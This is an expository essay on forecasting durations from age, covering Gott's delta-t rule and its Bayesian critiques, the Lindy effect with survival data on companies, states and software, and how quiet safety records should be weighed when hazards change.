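Gott said the bet was biased. In *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (Physics World, 2000), he predicted that his 95% range would hold for about 95% of the 24 dogs. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he adds that nobody should apply the formula to only the oldest or youngest dogs, because these are special by definition.

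I think accepting this reply means accepting Caves's point. Gott's rule uses only age, so if it were right for a dog of known age, it would be right for old dogs as well as young ones. It can work for the whole group while failing for every old dog in it. But Gott applied it to the Berlin Wall and the White Sox individually, knowing the age of each.

### The prior behind the rule

Given Caves's formula, we can ask which prior would make Gott's rule correct at a known age. In a 1994 letter criticising Gott, P. Buch restated the argument in Bayesian form, and Gott then used the restatement to defend it.

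1. Give the total duration D a prior that is flat in its logarithm, which means that the density is proportional to 1/D.

2. If the duration is D, a random moment in the thing's life is equally likely to find it at any age up to D, so the likelihood of the observed age is proportional to 1/D.

3. The posterior is then proportional to 1/D² for durations longer than T. The chance that D is at least (1 + Y)T is the area under that curve beyond (1 + Y)T, divided by the area beyond T, which is 1/(1 + Y).

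The prior suits someone with no idea of the relevant time scale. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about geysers. Clocks show that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. The visitor should expect the second to go on for longer. If no time scale is special, the two forecasts should differ only in that one is in minutes and the other in years, and only a prior proportional to 1/D achieves this.

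Caves accepts the arithmetic but says the steps combine two different populations. Something that lasts 100 years is ten times as likely to be in progress at a random moment as something that lasts ten. The second step assumes the thing is in progress, so the prior should already favour long durations in proportion to the duration D. That extra factor cancels the 1/D from the likelihood and leaves the original prior with durations shorter than the current age removed, as in his own formula. After this correction, a 1/D prior gives no forecast, because the posterior has an infinite total. Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/D² instead.

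Gott replied that the correction makes no difference when the typical duration is unknown. He calculates that if durations follow an exponential distribution, and their average is equally likely to fall in any factor-of-ten range, the 1/D prior holds both for all things of the kind and for those in progress. But this assumes that finding one in progress doesn't change the probabilities for the average. By Caves's reasoning, it is evidence that the average is long, and including that evidence restores the correction.

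Monton and Kierland answer more simply that the 1/D prior can describe things that exist now, rather than all those that have ever existed. The prior then already includes the preference for long durations, so adding it again would count it twice. They also point out that Caves's correction assumes that things of the kind in question start at random times. If every geyser in the park were erupting at the time of the visit, long-lived ones would not be over-represented.

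The two sides agree on what has to be true for Gott's rule to work, because a 1/D prior for things in progress is the same as a 1/D² prior for all things ever begun. Of all those things, ones lasting 10 to 100 years would have to be ten times as common as ones lasting 100 to 1,000 years. Caves says that only this prior justifies Gott's forecasts, but also that the rule is the best bet when no time scales can be identified. Monton and Kierland think the prior is reasonable for someone who knows almost nothing, but they concede that people seldom know so little.

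Bradley Monton changed his mind about Gott's rule. In 2001 he and Sherri Roush called the argument self-refuting and said that some versions conflict with Bayesian updating. In January 2005 he added a note to the paper's archive page saying that he now thought Gott "mostly right" when there is no other information. His later paper with Brian Kierland shows that the rule updates consistently. In 1969 the rule gave the Berlin Wall a 50% chance of reaching 1977 and a 25% chance of reaching 1993. In 1977, when the Wall was 16 years old, applying the rule again would have given it a 50% chance of reaching 1993. This is consistent with the 1969 estimates because half of 50% is 25%.

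### Two plays at once

In *Against the Copernicans*, Brian Weatherson (2007) found that applying the rule to everything leads to a contradiction. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for ten. The rule gives B a 50% chance of running for at least another ten weeks. The two plays have been running together for ten weeks, so the rule also gives a 50% chance that both will still be running ten weeks from now. If both figures are right, A is certain to still be running in ten weeks if B is, which is absurd.

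A reader replied that the rule can apply to each play separately but not to the combination. The Bayesian version supports this, because the overlap ends when either play closes, so its duration depends on theirs and can't have a scale-free prior of its own. If the plays are independent, A has a 91% chance of lasting another ten weeks, and the chance that both do is 45%. Weatherson's argument therefore refutes the claim that the rule holds for anything observed at a random moment, but doesn't rule out using it as a prior for some things.

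The same problem arises with first events. Suppose that neither of two kinds of disaster has occurred in 50 years. Gott's rule gives each a 17% chance of occurring in the next ten years. It also gives a 17% chance that at least one of them will occur, since the period without either is also 50 years. All three figures can be right only if both disasters occur in those ten years or neither does. If they are independent and each has a 17% chance, the chance of at least one is 31%. The forecaster has to decide whether to apply the rule to each disaster separately or to the combined category, because the rule doesn't specify which to use.

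### Tests on plays and world leaders

On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper appeared, Gott found out how long each of the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows then open had been running. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. *Marisol* had run for seven days and closed ten days later, while *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. The four shows still open had passed their lower limits.

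He also tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day. Of the 312 cases he counts as decided, the 95% range was right in 295 and wrong in 17, a success rate of 94.6%. A well-calibrated 95% range would be wrong in about 16.

These results show that the rule is calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which it gives a 95% probability happen about 95% of the time. They don't show that its forecasts are close to what happens, because Gott's range is so wide. The upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one, so a show that had been open for 100 days could close after another three days or another ten years, and the forecast would still count as a success.

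This calibration is to be expected, because a random moment falls in the middle 95% of a thing's life 95% of the time, however long the thing lasts. Gott's tests therefore mainly checked whether 27 May 1993 was an unusual date, such as one just after many countries had changed their leaders. A reader of Weatherson's post noted that forecasts made every month of the Berlin Wall's life would have been right except in roughly its first eight months and its last eight. At the start of November 1989, days before the Wall fell, the rule implied a 97.5% chance that it would last almost nine more months.

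Bill Clinton's presidency shows how much other information can narrow the range. Clinton had been president for 127 days on the date of Gott's test. Gott calculated three 95% ranges for Clinton's remaining time in office.

| Basis of the forecast | 95% range for the remaining time |
|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 days |

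Clinton left office 2,795 days later, within all three ranges. Gott considers the narrower ranges better than his own and recommends his rule only where such data don't exist.

A harder test is whether the rule is right at each age. Gott reports that his 95% range would work for 96% of the people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old. The rule failed the same kind of test on Caves's six dogs. Others have tested the rule too, though some of their tests were easy to pass. In September 1993, Landsberg, Dewynne and Please applied it to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years, and got a range of 4.3 months to 546 years. The Conservatives lost power 3.6 years later. Sempere's experiment with mathematical conjectures is more demanding because it uses forecasts of almost the same form to predict how many will be solved by a given date.

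Independent research supports the idea that age can be informative. Gott cites Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle's study of 2,256 leaders, which found that time already in power was the most reliable predictor of how much longer a leader would stay. This finding supports longer forecasts for longer-serving leaders, but not the formula 1/(1 + Y).

### When the rule is appropriate

Forecasters should use Gott's rule only when they know of no relevant time scale, such as a human lifespan, a term of office or the length of a baseball player's career. For a woman on her 50th birthday, another of Caves's examples, the rule gives a 50% chance that she will live to 100 and a one-in-three chance that she will live to 150. Setting an upper limit of 120 years on the same prior lowers her chance of reaching 100 to 14%, which is still far too high. Life tables would give a much better estimate.

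Where data on similar things exist, they should replace the rule. John Quiggin (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, pointed out that statisticians and social scientists already use survival analysis for questions such as how long a spell of unemployment will last. The philosopher Elliott Sober went further and said that someone without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that a forecaster may still need an estimate in the meantime. Their reply seems right, provided the forecaster replaces the estimate once better evidence arrives.

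Gott's rule also requires that the time at which someone asks the question not depend on the thing's age. Gott warns against applying it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland make the same point with an example in which geyser eruptions either all last one hour or all last many years. A visitor who happens to pass a geyser that has been erupting for a few minutes has evidence that eruptions last an hour, since a random moment would seldom fall so early in a long one. But if a guide brought the visitor to watch the eruption start, those few minutes are not evidence of its length, because the visitor would see the same thing either way.

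Weatherson mocked the rule by offering to bet on the iPhone, which had been on sale for about three weeks. Under the rule, it had a 50% chance of lasting another three weeks and about a 0.3% chance of still being on sale in 2026, which it is. But he was writing about the iPhone then because it was new, so its age was weak evidence of how long it would last.

People often ask about a first accident because a technology has just launched. Gott's rule doesn't apply in that case, because they aren't asking at a random point in the accident-free period. Three months after the launch, for example, the rule would give an unjustified 80% chance of a first serious accident within the next year.

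## The Lindy effect: how it arises and where the data show it

Gott's rule predicts long futures for old things without using any data about them. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer expected future the longer they have lasted. Researchers can look for it in survival records of books, companies or states. The effect matters for events that have never happened because a forecaster needs to know whether the length of an event's absence is a reason to expect the absence to continue.

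### From comedians to technologies

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a delicatessen. In 1964 Albert Goldman told an anecdote about its customers in which a comedian's past exposure predicted how much longer the comedian's career would last. In 1982 Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name for the claim that a person's collected works will, on average, grow by as much in the future as they already have. Ord doubts whether Goldman and Mandelbrot were describing the same principle.

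Nassim Taleb developed the idea in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. He wrote that a book in print for 40 years can expect another 40, and that if it survives ten more years, it can expect another 50. He also wrote that each year of survival doubles the additional life expectancy. That must be a slip, since in his example ten more years of survival raise it only from 40 years to 50.

Taleb limited the effect to nonperishable things, meaning those with no natural upper limit on their lifespan, and suggested that such things must contain information, as books and technologies do. Ord rejects both conditions. So many insects and frogs die young that an individual's expected remaining life grows as it survives its early days, even though these animals are perishable. Buildings also show the effect, though they contain no more information than many things that don't show it.

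The term "Lindy effect" is used for two claims. The broad claim, which is Taleb's official definition, is that expected remaining life increases with age. The narrow claim is that expected remaining life equals age. If a company's expected remaining life grew by one month for every decade it survived, the broad claim would be true of it but the narrow claim would not, so evidence for the broad claim does not justify the narrow one.

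### The mean and the median need different power laws

S(t) is the chance that something lasts beyond age t. If the hazard rate is constant, S(t) falls exponentially, and the thing's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. When the hazard rate keeps falling with age, each halving of the survivors takes longer than the one before, which is the broad Lindy effect.

The narrow effect requires a hazard rate that falls in proportion to age, such as α/t for some constant α. The survival curve is then a power law, with S(t) proportional to t^(−α), which statisticians call a Pareto distribution. The chance that something of age t lasts at least a further x is

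(t/(t + x))^α.

Integrating this chance over all values of x gives the average remaining life, t/(α − 1), when α is above 1. The average equals the present age when α is 2. Setting the chance to one half and solving for x gives the median remaining life, (2^(1/α) − 1)t, which equals the present age when α is 1.

| Exponent α | Average remaining life | Median remaining life | Chance of lasting as long again |
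|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal to age | 0.41 times age | 25% |
| 1 | Infinite | Equal to age | 50% |
| 1/2 | Infinite | 3 times age | 71% |

The average and the median remaining life therefore can't both equal the age, so anyone stating the narrow effect has to choose one. Taleb uses the average, which implies an exponent of 2. His 40-year-old book would then have an average of 40 more years in print, but an even chance of going out of print within 17. Gott's rule uses the median, which implies an exponent of 1.

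Some writers give the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the exponent used here. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on how long signals from alien technologies might last, derives a density exponent above 2 from the average version of the law. That corresponds to an exponent above 1 here.

Few real lifetimes follow a power law exactly. Cook, in a post on the mathematics of Taleb's claim, replies that the power law only simplifies the calculation and that any falling hazard rate gives the same qualitative conclusion. This defends the broad claim well, but it doesn't justify using something's age as the actual estimate of its remaining lifetime.

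### An unknown rate is enough

A falling hazard rate seems to mean that the thing is getting sturdier. Ord's main result is that it need not mean this. Suppose that something has a constant but unknown hazard rate k, and that every value from 0 to some maximum K is equally likely. This is the flat prior behind the time-invariant rule, with a ceiling added. The chance of reaching age t is then

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt).

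Once Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), a power law with an exponent of 1. The median remaining life then equals the age, although the true hazard rate has not changed. Survival has made higher rates less likely, so the estimate of the rate has fallen.

The same formula describes a population whose members have different constant failure rates. Those with high rates tend to fail first, so the survivors are increasingly those with low rates. Ord gives the example of radioactive atoms. An atom of a given isotope that has survived 999 years is as likely to decay in the next year as it was in its first, so no single isotope shows the Lindy effect, but a mixture of isotopes does. This is a counterexample to Taleb's claim that the effect applies at every level of detail, to each type of car as well as to cars in general.

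The result depends on allowing rates arbitrarily close to zero. The table compares two cases in which the rate is constant and all values in a range are equally likely. The range runs from 0 to 20% a year in the first case and starts at 2% in the second.

| Age in years | Average hazard, rates from 0 | Median remaining life | Average hazard, rates from 2% | Median remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
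| 10 | 6.9% | 13 years | 8.4% | 9 years |
| 50 | 2.0% | 50 years | 4.0% | 19 years |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 years | 3.0% | 24 years |
| 500 | 0.2% | 500 years | 2.2% | 32 years |

With a minimum rate of 2%, the median remaining life cannot exceed 35 years, however old the thing is. The Lindy effect appears at first but then fades, because after a few centuries nearly all the survivors have rates close to the minimum and we learn little more from further survival.

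Ord also considers things that wear out. Suppose the hazard rate is k times age raised to the power β, with k unknown as before. The survival curve still ends in a power law, now with an exponent of β + 1. If β is 1, each item's hazard rate doubles when its age doubles, yet the exponent is 2 and the average remaining life equals the current age. Mandelbrot's version of the law can therefore hold for a population in which every member is steadily deteriorating.

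The effect disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially. With the same uncertainty about k, the median remaining life levels off at the time the hazard takes to double. Human mortality grows roughly this way. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles about every six to seven years. Life tables also leave little uncertainty about the rate, so we learn almost nothing about a person's sturdiness from their surviving another year, while their risk of dying keeps rising.

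### Taleb's explanations

In *Antifragile*, Taleb attributes the effect mainly to things that gain strength from shocks, which he describes as aging in reverse. An institution that learns from each crisis would be an example. But he also remarks that the technologies prone to aging are already dead, which explains the effect by selection. Ord's mixture shows that selection alone can produce the effect. Since both explanations can produce the same survival curve, telling them apart would require examining individual items closely or testing the same item repeatedly.

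In 2021 Taleb proposed another mechanism. Everything starts with the same level of health, which then moves up or down at random, with no tendency in either direction. A thing dies when its health reaches a fixed minimum. Here too, age is a sign of good health but not its cause. If something has lasted a long time, its health is probably well above the minimum, so it is likely to last a good while longer. This random walk gives an exponent of 1/2, which makes the median remaining life three times the current age.

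The organisation theorist Daniel Levinthal had used almost the same model in 1991, with an organisation's stock of resources in place of health. *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, by Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, describes his results from fitting it to a set of real organisations. A standard analysis of failure rates suggested that young organisations were most at risk, but the random-walk model, which allows for the early loss of organisations with few resources, suggested that individual organisations were becoming weaker with age.

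For a forecaster who knows only the age of something, the mechanism behind the Lindy effect matters only when conditions change. Le Mens and colleagues discuss theorists who argue that selection favours organisations with dependable routines, and that these routines make it hard to adapt. Such an organisation's long record would then be a poor guide to how it will do under new conditions.

### What a test has to show

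Evidence for the Lindy effect must show that the hazard rate falls with age. A list of famous old books or companies can't show this, because it leaves out the ones that failed and the years they were at risk. Even a complete record can mislead in several ways.

The most obvious problem is how to count cases that are still alive. Suppose that ten restaurants open, that five close after an average of four years, and that the other five are still open after 20. Counting only the restaurants that closed gives five closures in 20 restaurant-years, or 25% a year. Adding the survivors' 100 years gives five closures in 120 restaurant-years, or 4.2% a year. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), a study of how long lines of source code last, reports that more than half of the lines in its data were never deleted. An analysis of only the deleted lines would leave out most of the data, including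 the longest-lived lines. Survival analysis includes surviving cases by recording that each lasted at least as long as it was observed.

The opposite problem arises with things that were already old when observation began. A study that starts in 1950 can include a company founded in 1900 only because it survived its first 50 years. Those years shouldn't count as exposure, because a company that failed in 1920 could not have entered the data.

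Start dates can be ambiguous as well, particularly after mergers. *Firm Age and Performance* (Loderer and Waelchli, 2010) gives the example of AOL Time Warner, which AOL and Time Warner formed by merging in 2000. In 2004 the company had been on the stock market for 4, 12 or 40 years, depending on whether one counts from the merger, from 1992, when AOL entered the standard database, or from 1964, when Time Warner did.

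The forecaster also has to define what counts as an end. A company may carry on much as before after another firm buys it, and a new dynasty may take over an old state and keep most of its institutions. Whether to count these as ends depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

With sound data, a falling hazard rate establishes the broad effect for the population. The narrow effect is much harder to establish because the hazard rate must follow α/t, halving each time the age doubles and so falling by 80% between the ages of 5 and 25.

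### Companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed 26,561 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcies and liquidations for 8%.

They concluded that the hazard rate is roughly constant, so an old company is about as likely to disappear next year as a young one. This held across business sectors, and for mergers as well as other deaths. The typical half-life, the time in which half of a group of companies disappears, was about ten years. Including the surviving companies raised the estimate, from 7.0 years when Daepp and colleagues used only companies that had both appeared and disappeared, to between 10.5 and 11.9 years with the three methods that counted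 survivors.

The hazard rate is only approximately constant. Fewer companies died in their first few years than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because they had just raised money by selling shares. The curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to the deaths levels off at 92.5%, as if the remaining companies would never die. Taken literally, it implies that the hazard rate falls from 6.8% a year at the start to 5.5% at age 20 and 2.9% at age 40. The curve for 1975 to 2009 levels off at 76.5% and implies a rate of 3.1% by age 20. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that more companies may survive to extreme ages than a constant rate would predict. They preferred to check their results on the period from 1975 because almost no company in the database died before then, which suggests that its compilers left out many that failed.

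A constant rate also fits very old companies poorly. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at 10% a year, 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach age 100 and none would reach 200. When they included the survivors, they estimated a lower rate of 5.8%, at which about 300,000 would reach 100 and about 900 would reach 200. Even at that rate, there is practically no chance that a company would last as long as Kongo Gumi, which began in Japan in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. A few companies must have had much lower rates than the rest, as in Ord's mixture, though most of the oldest were never listed on a North American stock exchange.

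Loderer and Waelchli (2013), in *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, came to a different conclusion from similar data. They followed 10,219 listed American companies from 1978 to 2009, excluding financial firms, utilities and companies listed for less than five years. They counted age from incorporation and estimated the risks of takeover and of financial failure separately. Both risks fell with age, and the predicted risk for a company aged 25 was as much as 35% lower than for one aged 5.

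Loderer and Waelchli expected the opposite, since companies tend to run out of opportunities for growth. They explain the decline by arguing that old companies offer a buyer little room for improvement, while experience and reputation protect them from failure. The decline remained when they controlled for size, profitability and other characteristics, and allowed for differences between companies that the data don't show. Simple selection therefore doesn't seem to explain all of it. In distressed industries, however, the risk of financial failure rose with age.

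The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Loderer and Waelchli estimate that about 30% of companies that reach the age of 20 will reach 40 as independent firms, and the constant rate of 5.8% a year from Daepp and colleagues gives 31%. They disagree about whether the risk declines modestly with age. Neither result is close to the narrow Lindy effect, which requires the risk to fall by 80% between the ages of 5 and 25. Loderer and Waelchli find a decline of 35%.

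A company can become less likely to disappear as it ages, even as its profitability and growth decline. Loderer and Waelchli (2010) found that profitability, growth, investment and research spending fell with age among 10,930 listed companies.

Studies of industries have more often found that risk falls with age. Loderer and Waelchli describe this as the prevailing result for individual plants, and cite work by Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson, who attributed it to owners becoming more certain of their costs. An owner who finds a plant expensive to run closes it early, which leaves the cheaper plants. This is selection again, and it is strongest soon after opening. Companies listed on a stock exchange went through much of this selection while growing large enough to list, which may be why their hazard rate looks flatter.

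Organisation theorists have found almost every pattern in how the risk of failure changes with an organisation's age. Some describe a liability of newness, in which the risk is highest at the start. Others describe a liability of adolescence, in which initial capital protects an organisation for a while and the risk then rises before it falls. A third group finds obsolescence, in which the risk increases at old ages as an organisation becomes less suited to its environment.

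Part of the disagreement comes from how studies treat size. According to Le Mens and colleagues, studies of old organisations tend to find that risk falls with age if they ignore size, but rises with age if they control for it. Large organisations fail less often, so the survivors are larger on average than the original group. A forecaster who knows only an organisation's age should therefore use the results that ignore size. A forecaster who also knows its size should compare it with others of the same size, and in that group the older organisations may well be more likely to fail.

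Le Mens and colleagues tested for obsolescence with an extended random walk that allows performance to decline at old ages. They fitted it to 553 American microbreweries and 929 brewpubs, which serve their beer on the premises. Only the brewpubs showed obsolescence, and even for them the decline term improved the fit only slightly. This is modest evidence that two closely related kinds of business can age differently.

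### States, dynasties and rulers

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. The data covered 42 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600, according to *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). If this risk, the hazard rate, varies as a power of age, 42 complete lifetimes give its change per doubling of age only to within about 17% either way. That is precise enough to reject the narrow Lindy effect, under which the rate would halve with each doubling, but not to rule out a slow rise or fall.

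A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), did find that the risk of termination increased steeply over roughly a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. The main survival analysis covered 324 premodern states. According to an article on the website Resilience, a second database of 291 political entities gave a similar result. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality or increasing complexity may weaken states over time.

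If the measured rise in the average hazard rate is real, it is strong evidence that individual states became more vulnerable. Fragile states fail first, which can only lower the average among the survivors. For the average to rise, the risk to the typical state must have risen even faster.

The way researchers date and select states could, however, have created some of this rise. The main database includes a state only if its institutions could function without relying on a ruler's charisma and if it ruled beyond a single city. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would probably fail the first condition, so its early collapse would be missing from the data. Kemp, who built the database and was one of Scheffer's co-authors, also excluded 30 political entities because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states.

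The end dates raise similar doubts. Kemp's database counts a change of dynasty or political form, such as Rome's change from republic to empire, as an end. He hopes a later version will separate such changes from real collapses. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) adds that the study stopped at 1800 and left out more recent states, partly because they still exist. Leaving out surviving states, instead of counting the years they have lasted so far, could make old states look more fragile than they are.

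Whether the hazard rate falls can depend on whether the data cover dynasties or individual rulers. Kemp describes a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, from 221 BC to 1912, whose durations followed a power law, which implies a falling hazard rate. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, examines the reigns of individual emperors over the same period. These ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so an emperor who had ruled for 30 years was as likely to last another ten as one who had just taken the throne. This is surprising, since the older emperor was also closer to a natural death.

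*Cliophysics*, a study of political change in Africa, found that political systems in many countries had U-shaped failure rates. The risk was high while a system was new, then lower and fairly constant, then higher again as the government lost legitimacy. Someone who looked only at the early years would see a Lindy effect and might expect the risk to keep falling when it was about to rise.

### Software and stored knowledge

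Technologies are Taleb's favourite examples, but the Lindy effect is hard to test on them because they seldom disappear completely. A commenter on Cook's post suggests counting a technology as dead when its use falls below some level. But the measured lifespan would depend on the level chosen, and a technology counted as dead could come back into use.

*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measures how long links in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, last before new information replaces them. Older links were less likely to need replacing. The best fit was a log-normal distribution, in which the hazard rate rises to a peak and then declines, and in every group of links it was declining over most of the ages observed. This supports the broad Lindy effect. According to the paper, a mixture of items with different typical lifespans would produce approximately this curve,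 so the pattern could arise because some facts are more permanent than others.

*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) reports that scientific software projects survived for an average of 6.4 years within a 15-year period, with field averages ranging from 5.7 years in computer science to 7.9 in mathematics. These averages exclude survival beyond 15 years, so they understate full lifespans. They also don't show whether the hazard rate rises or falls as projects age. A constant rate of about 13.5% a year would give an average of 6.4 years, but so would many rising or falling rates.

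Combining fields that change at different speeds should be expected to produce a Lindy effect, even if age makes no difference within any field, because projects in the slower-changing fields make up a growing share of the survivors. A forecaster who knows a project's field should use the figures for that field, and will usually find that age improves the forecast less than the combined figures suggested.

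### Forecasting the end of a long absence

| Kind of thing | Hazard rate as age increases | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Roughly constant, or falling moderately | Strong on the level of risk, moderate on the direction |
| Industrial plants | Falling | Moderate, since many studies agree but selection may explain it |
| Old organisations of a given size | Often rising | Moderate, with differences between industries |
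| Ancient empires | Roughly constant | Weak, from 42 cases |
| Premodern states | Rising for two centuries, then level | Moderate, but sensitive to how researchers date states |
| Chinese dynasties | Falling | Weak, from 22 cases |
| Reigns of Chinese emperors | Constant | Moderate, from one country |
| African political systems | Often high, then constant, then rising | Weak to moderate |
| Links in knowledge graphs | Falling over most observed ages | Moderate, from one recent study |

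Age therefore does not always predict a long future. Knowing how long a listed company has gone without failing or being taken over adds little to an estimate based only on the fact that it is listed. Under Gott's rule, a listed company aged 50 has a 17% chance of disappearing within ten years, and one aged 5 has a 67% chance. The constant rate from Daepp and colleagues gives 44% for both.

For an event that has never happened anywhere, there may be no such class, and the rate itself is uncertain. Ord's result then gives a sound reason to treat the absence as Lindy. The estimate falls with each year without the event even if the world has not become any safer, so a falling estimate is not a sign that precautions are working or that they are no longer necessary.

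The exponent determines how reassuring the absence is. It corresponds to the number of imagined occurrences in Sevilla and Erdil's formula, so an exponent of 1 gives the time-invariant rule. After 100 quiet years, the chance of the event in the next ten is 4.7% with an exponent of 1/2, 9.1% with an exponent of 1 and 17.4% with an exponent of 2. Forecasters can't tell from a single absence which exponent is right, so they should either choose one based on comparable cases or give a forecast that covers the range.

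Forecasting the chance of the event within a stated period is safer than forecasting the average time until it happens. Ord points out that with an exponent of 1 or less, the average depends entirely on durations far longer than anyone has observed.

The calculation should also include evidence of a minimum risk. Suppose a dam has stood for 300 years, and engineers know from similar dams that its chance of failure is at least 1 in 200 a year. The time-invariant rule gives a 3.2% chance of failure in the next ten years, which is below the 4.9% that the minimum alone implies. Starting the flat prior at the minimum rate instead of zero multiplies the dam's chance of surviving those ten years by exp(−10/200), which raises its chance of failure to 7.9%. Another 300 years without failure would lower the ten-year chance only to 6.4%.

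## How much a quiet safety record is worth when the hazard is changing

The estimate for the dam assumed that its hazard rate, though unknown, was the same in all 300 years. Hazards often change. A chemical plant may cut its maintenance budget, or an airline may switch to a new type of aircraft. Quiet years before such a change are weaker evidence about next year than quiet years after it.

### Known changes in the hazard

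Sometimes a forecaster doesn't know the hazard rate but knows how it has changed. Write the hazard rate at time u as r × g(u), where r is an unknown constant and g(u) is the known relative hazard. Cutting the period into short slices, as for a constant rate, gives the chance of no event up to time T as

exp(−rG), where G = ∫ g(u) du from 0 to T.

The quantity rG is the cumulative hazard. The formula is exp(−rT) with G in place of T, so the earlier results still hold with the same substitution. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/G on r. If the period ahead adds a relative hazard of h, the time-invariant rule gives the probability of the event in that period as h/(G + h).

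Suppose a chemical plant has run for 20 years without an explosion. A year ago its owner cut maintenance, and engineers judge that this permanently raised the risk tenfold. If a year at the old risk counts as one unit of exposure, the first 19 years count as 19 units and the last year as 10, or 29 in total. That is equivalent to only 2.9 years at the new risk. Next year will add another 10 units, so the chance of an explosion next year is 10/39, or 26%. Ignoring the change would give 1/21, or 5%.

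| Risk since the change, relative to the first 19 years | Chance of an explosion next year |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.5% |
| The same | 4.8% |
| 3 times | 12% |
| 10 times | 26% |
| 100 times | 46% |

For very large increases, the estimate approaches 50%, the same as the rule gives after a single quiet year. The first 19 years then have almost no effect on it.

How much the change raises the estimate depends on the prior. If comparable plants suggest a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the estimate for next year is 0.3% without the change and 3.0% with it, almost a tenfold increase. Under the flat prior the increase is only about fivefold, because that prior gives more weight to high rates, and getting through a year of high risk is strong evidence against them.

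The calculation resembles counting flights instead of years, except that the risk per flight changes rather than the number of flights. We have to estimate the relative hazard from outside evidence, such as what happened at other plants after similar cuts. We can't estimate it from twenty quiet years, because a steady risk and a rising one make that record equally probable if their cumulative hazard is the same.

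### Changes that nobody noticed

Forecasters often know only that conditions might have changed. Suppose a plant is either well run, with a 1% chance of an explosion each year, or badly run, with a 20% chance. The two were equally likely when the plant opened. Each year there is also a 10% chance that new managers or equipment reset conditions, making the two equally likely again. Outsiders can't see the resets.

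After each quiet year, the forecaster lowers the probability that the plant is badly run, then moves it a tenth of the way back to 50% to allow for a reset.

| Quiet years | Chance of an explosion next year, no resets | Chance with a 10% yearly chance of a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

With resets, the second decade of quiet hardly changes the estimate, and no record, however long, can bring it below 4.9%.

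A quicker method is to weight each past year by the chance that no reset has occurred since. If the chance of a reset is 10% a year, the latest year counts in full, the one before it as 0.9 of a year, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. Twenty quiet years then count as 8.8, and even an endless record would count as only 10. With 8.8 years instead of 20, the time-invariant rule gives a 10% chance of the event next year instead of 5%. The method is approximate because a quiet year is also some evidence that no reset for the worse has occurred. The chance of a reset is also a judgement, and the best guide is how often similar plants have changed owners, equipment or procedures.

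### What failure-free software can show

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have to show that programs that keep changing have very low failure rates. One requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a system only just meets that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

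Failure-free running supports only modest claims about the future. Under the time-invariant rule, which can also be derived from a flat prior, an observer would need to see a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running together. They add that testing would take even longer if the chance of failure changed over time.

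Engineers also improve programs by fixing each fault as it appears, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The rest seldom cause failures, so they are harder to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the testing time grew 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement for six programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that needed removing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

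Each fix can also mean that the safety record has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. In some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) justifies this on the grounds that certification requires confidence only in, say, the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If no failure occurs in those months, that record supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

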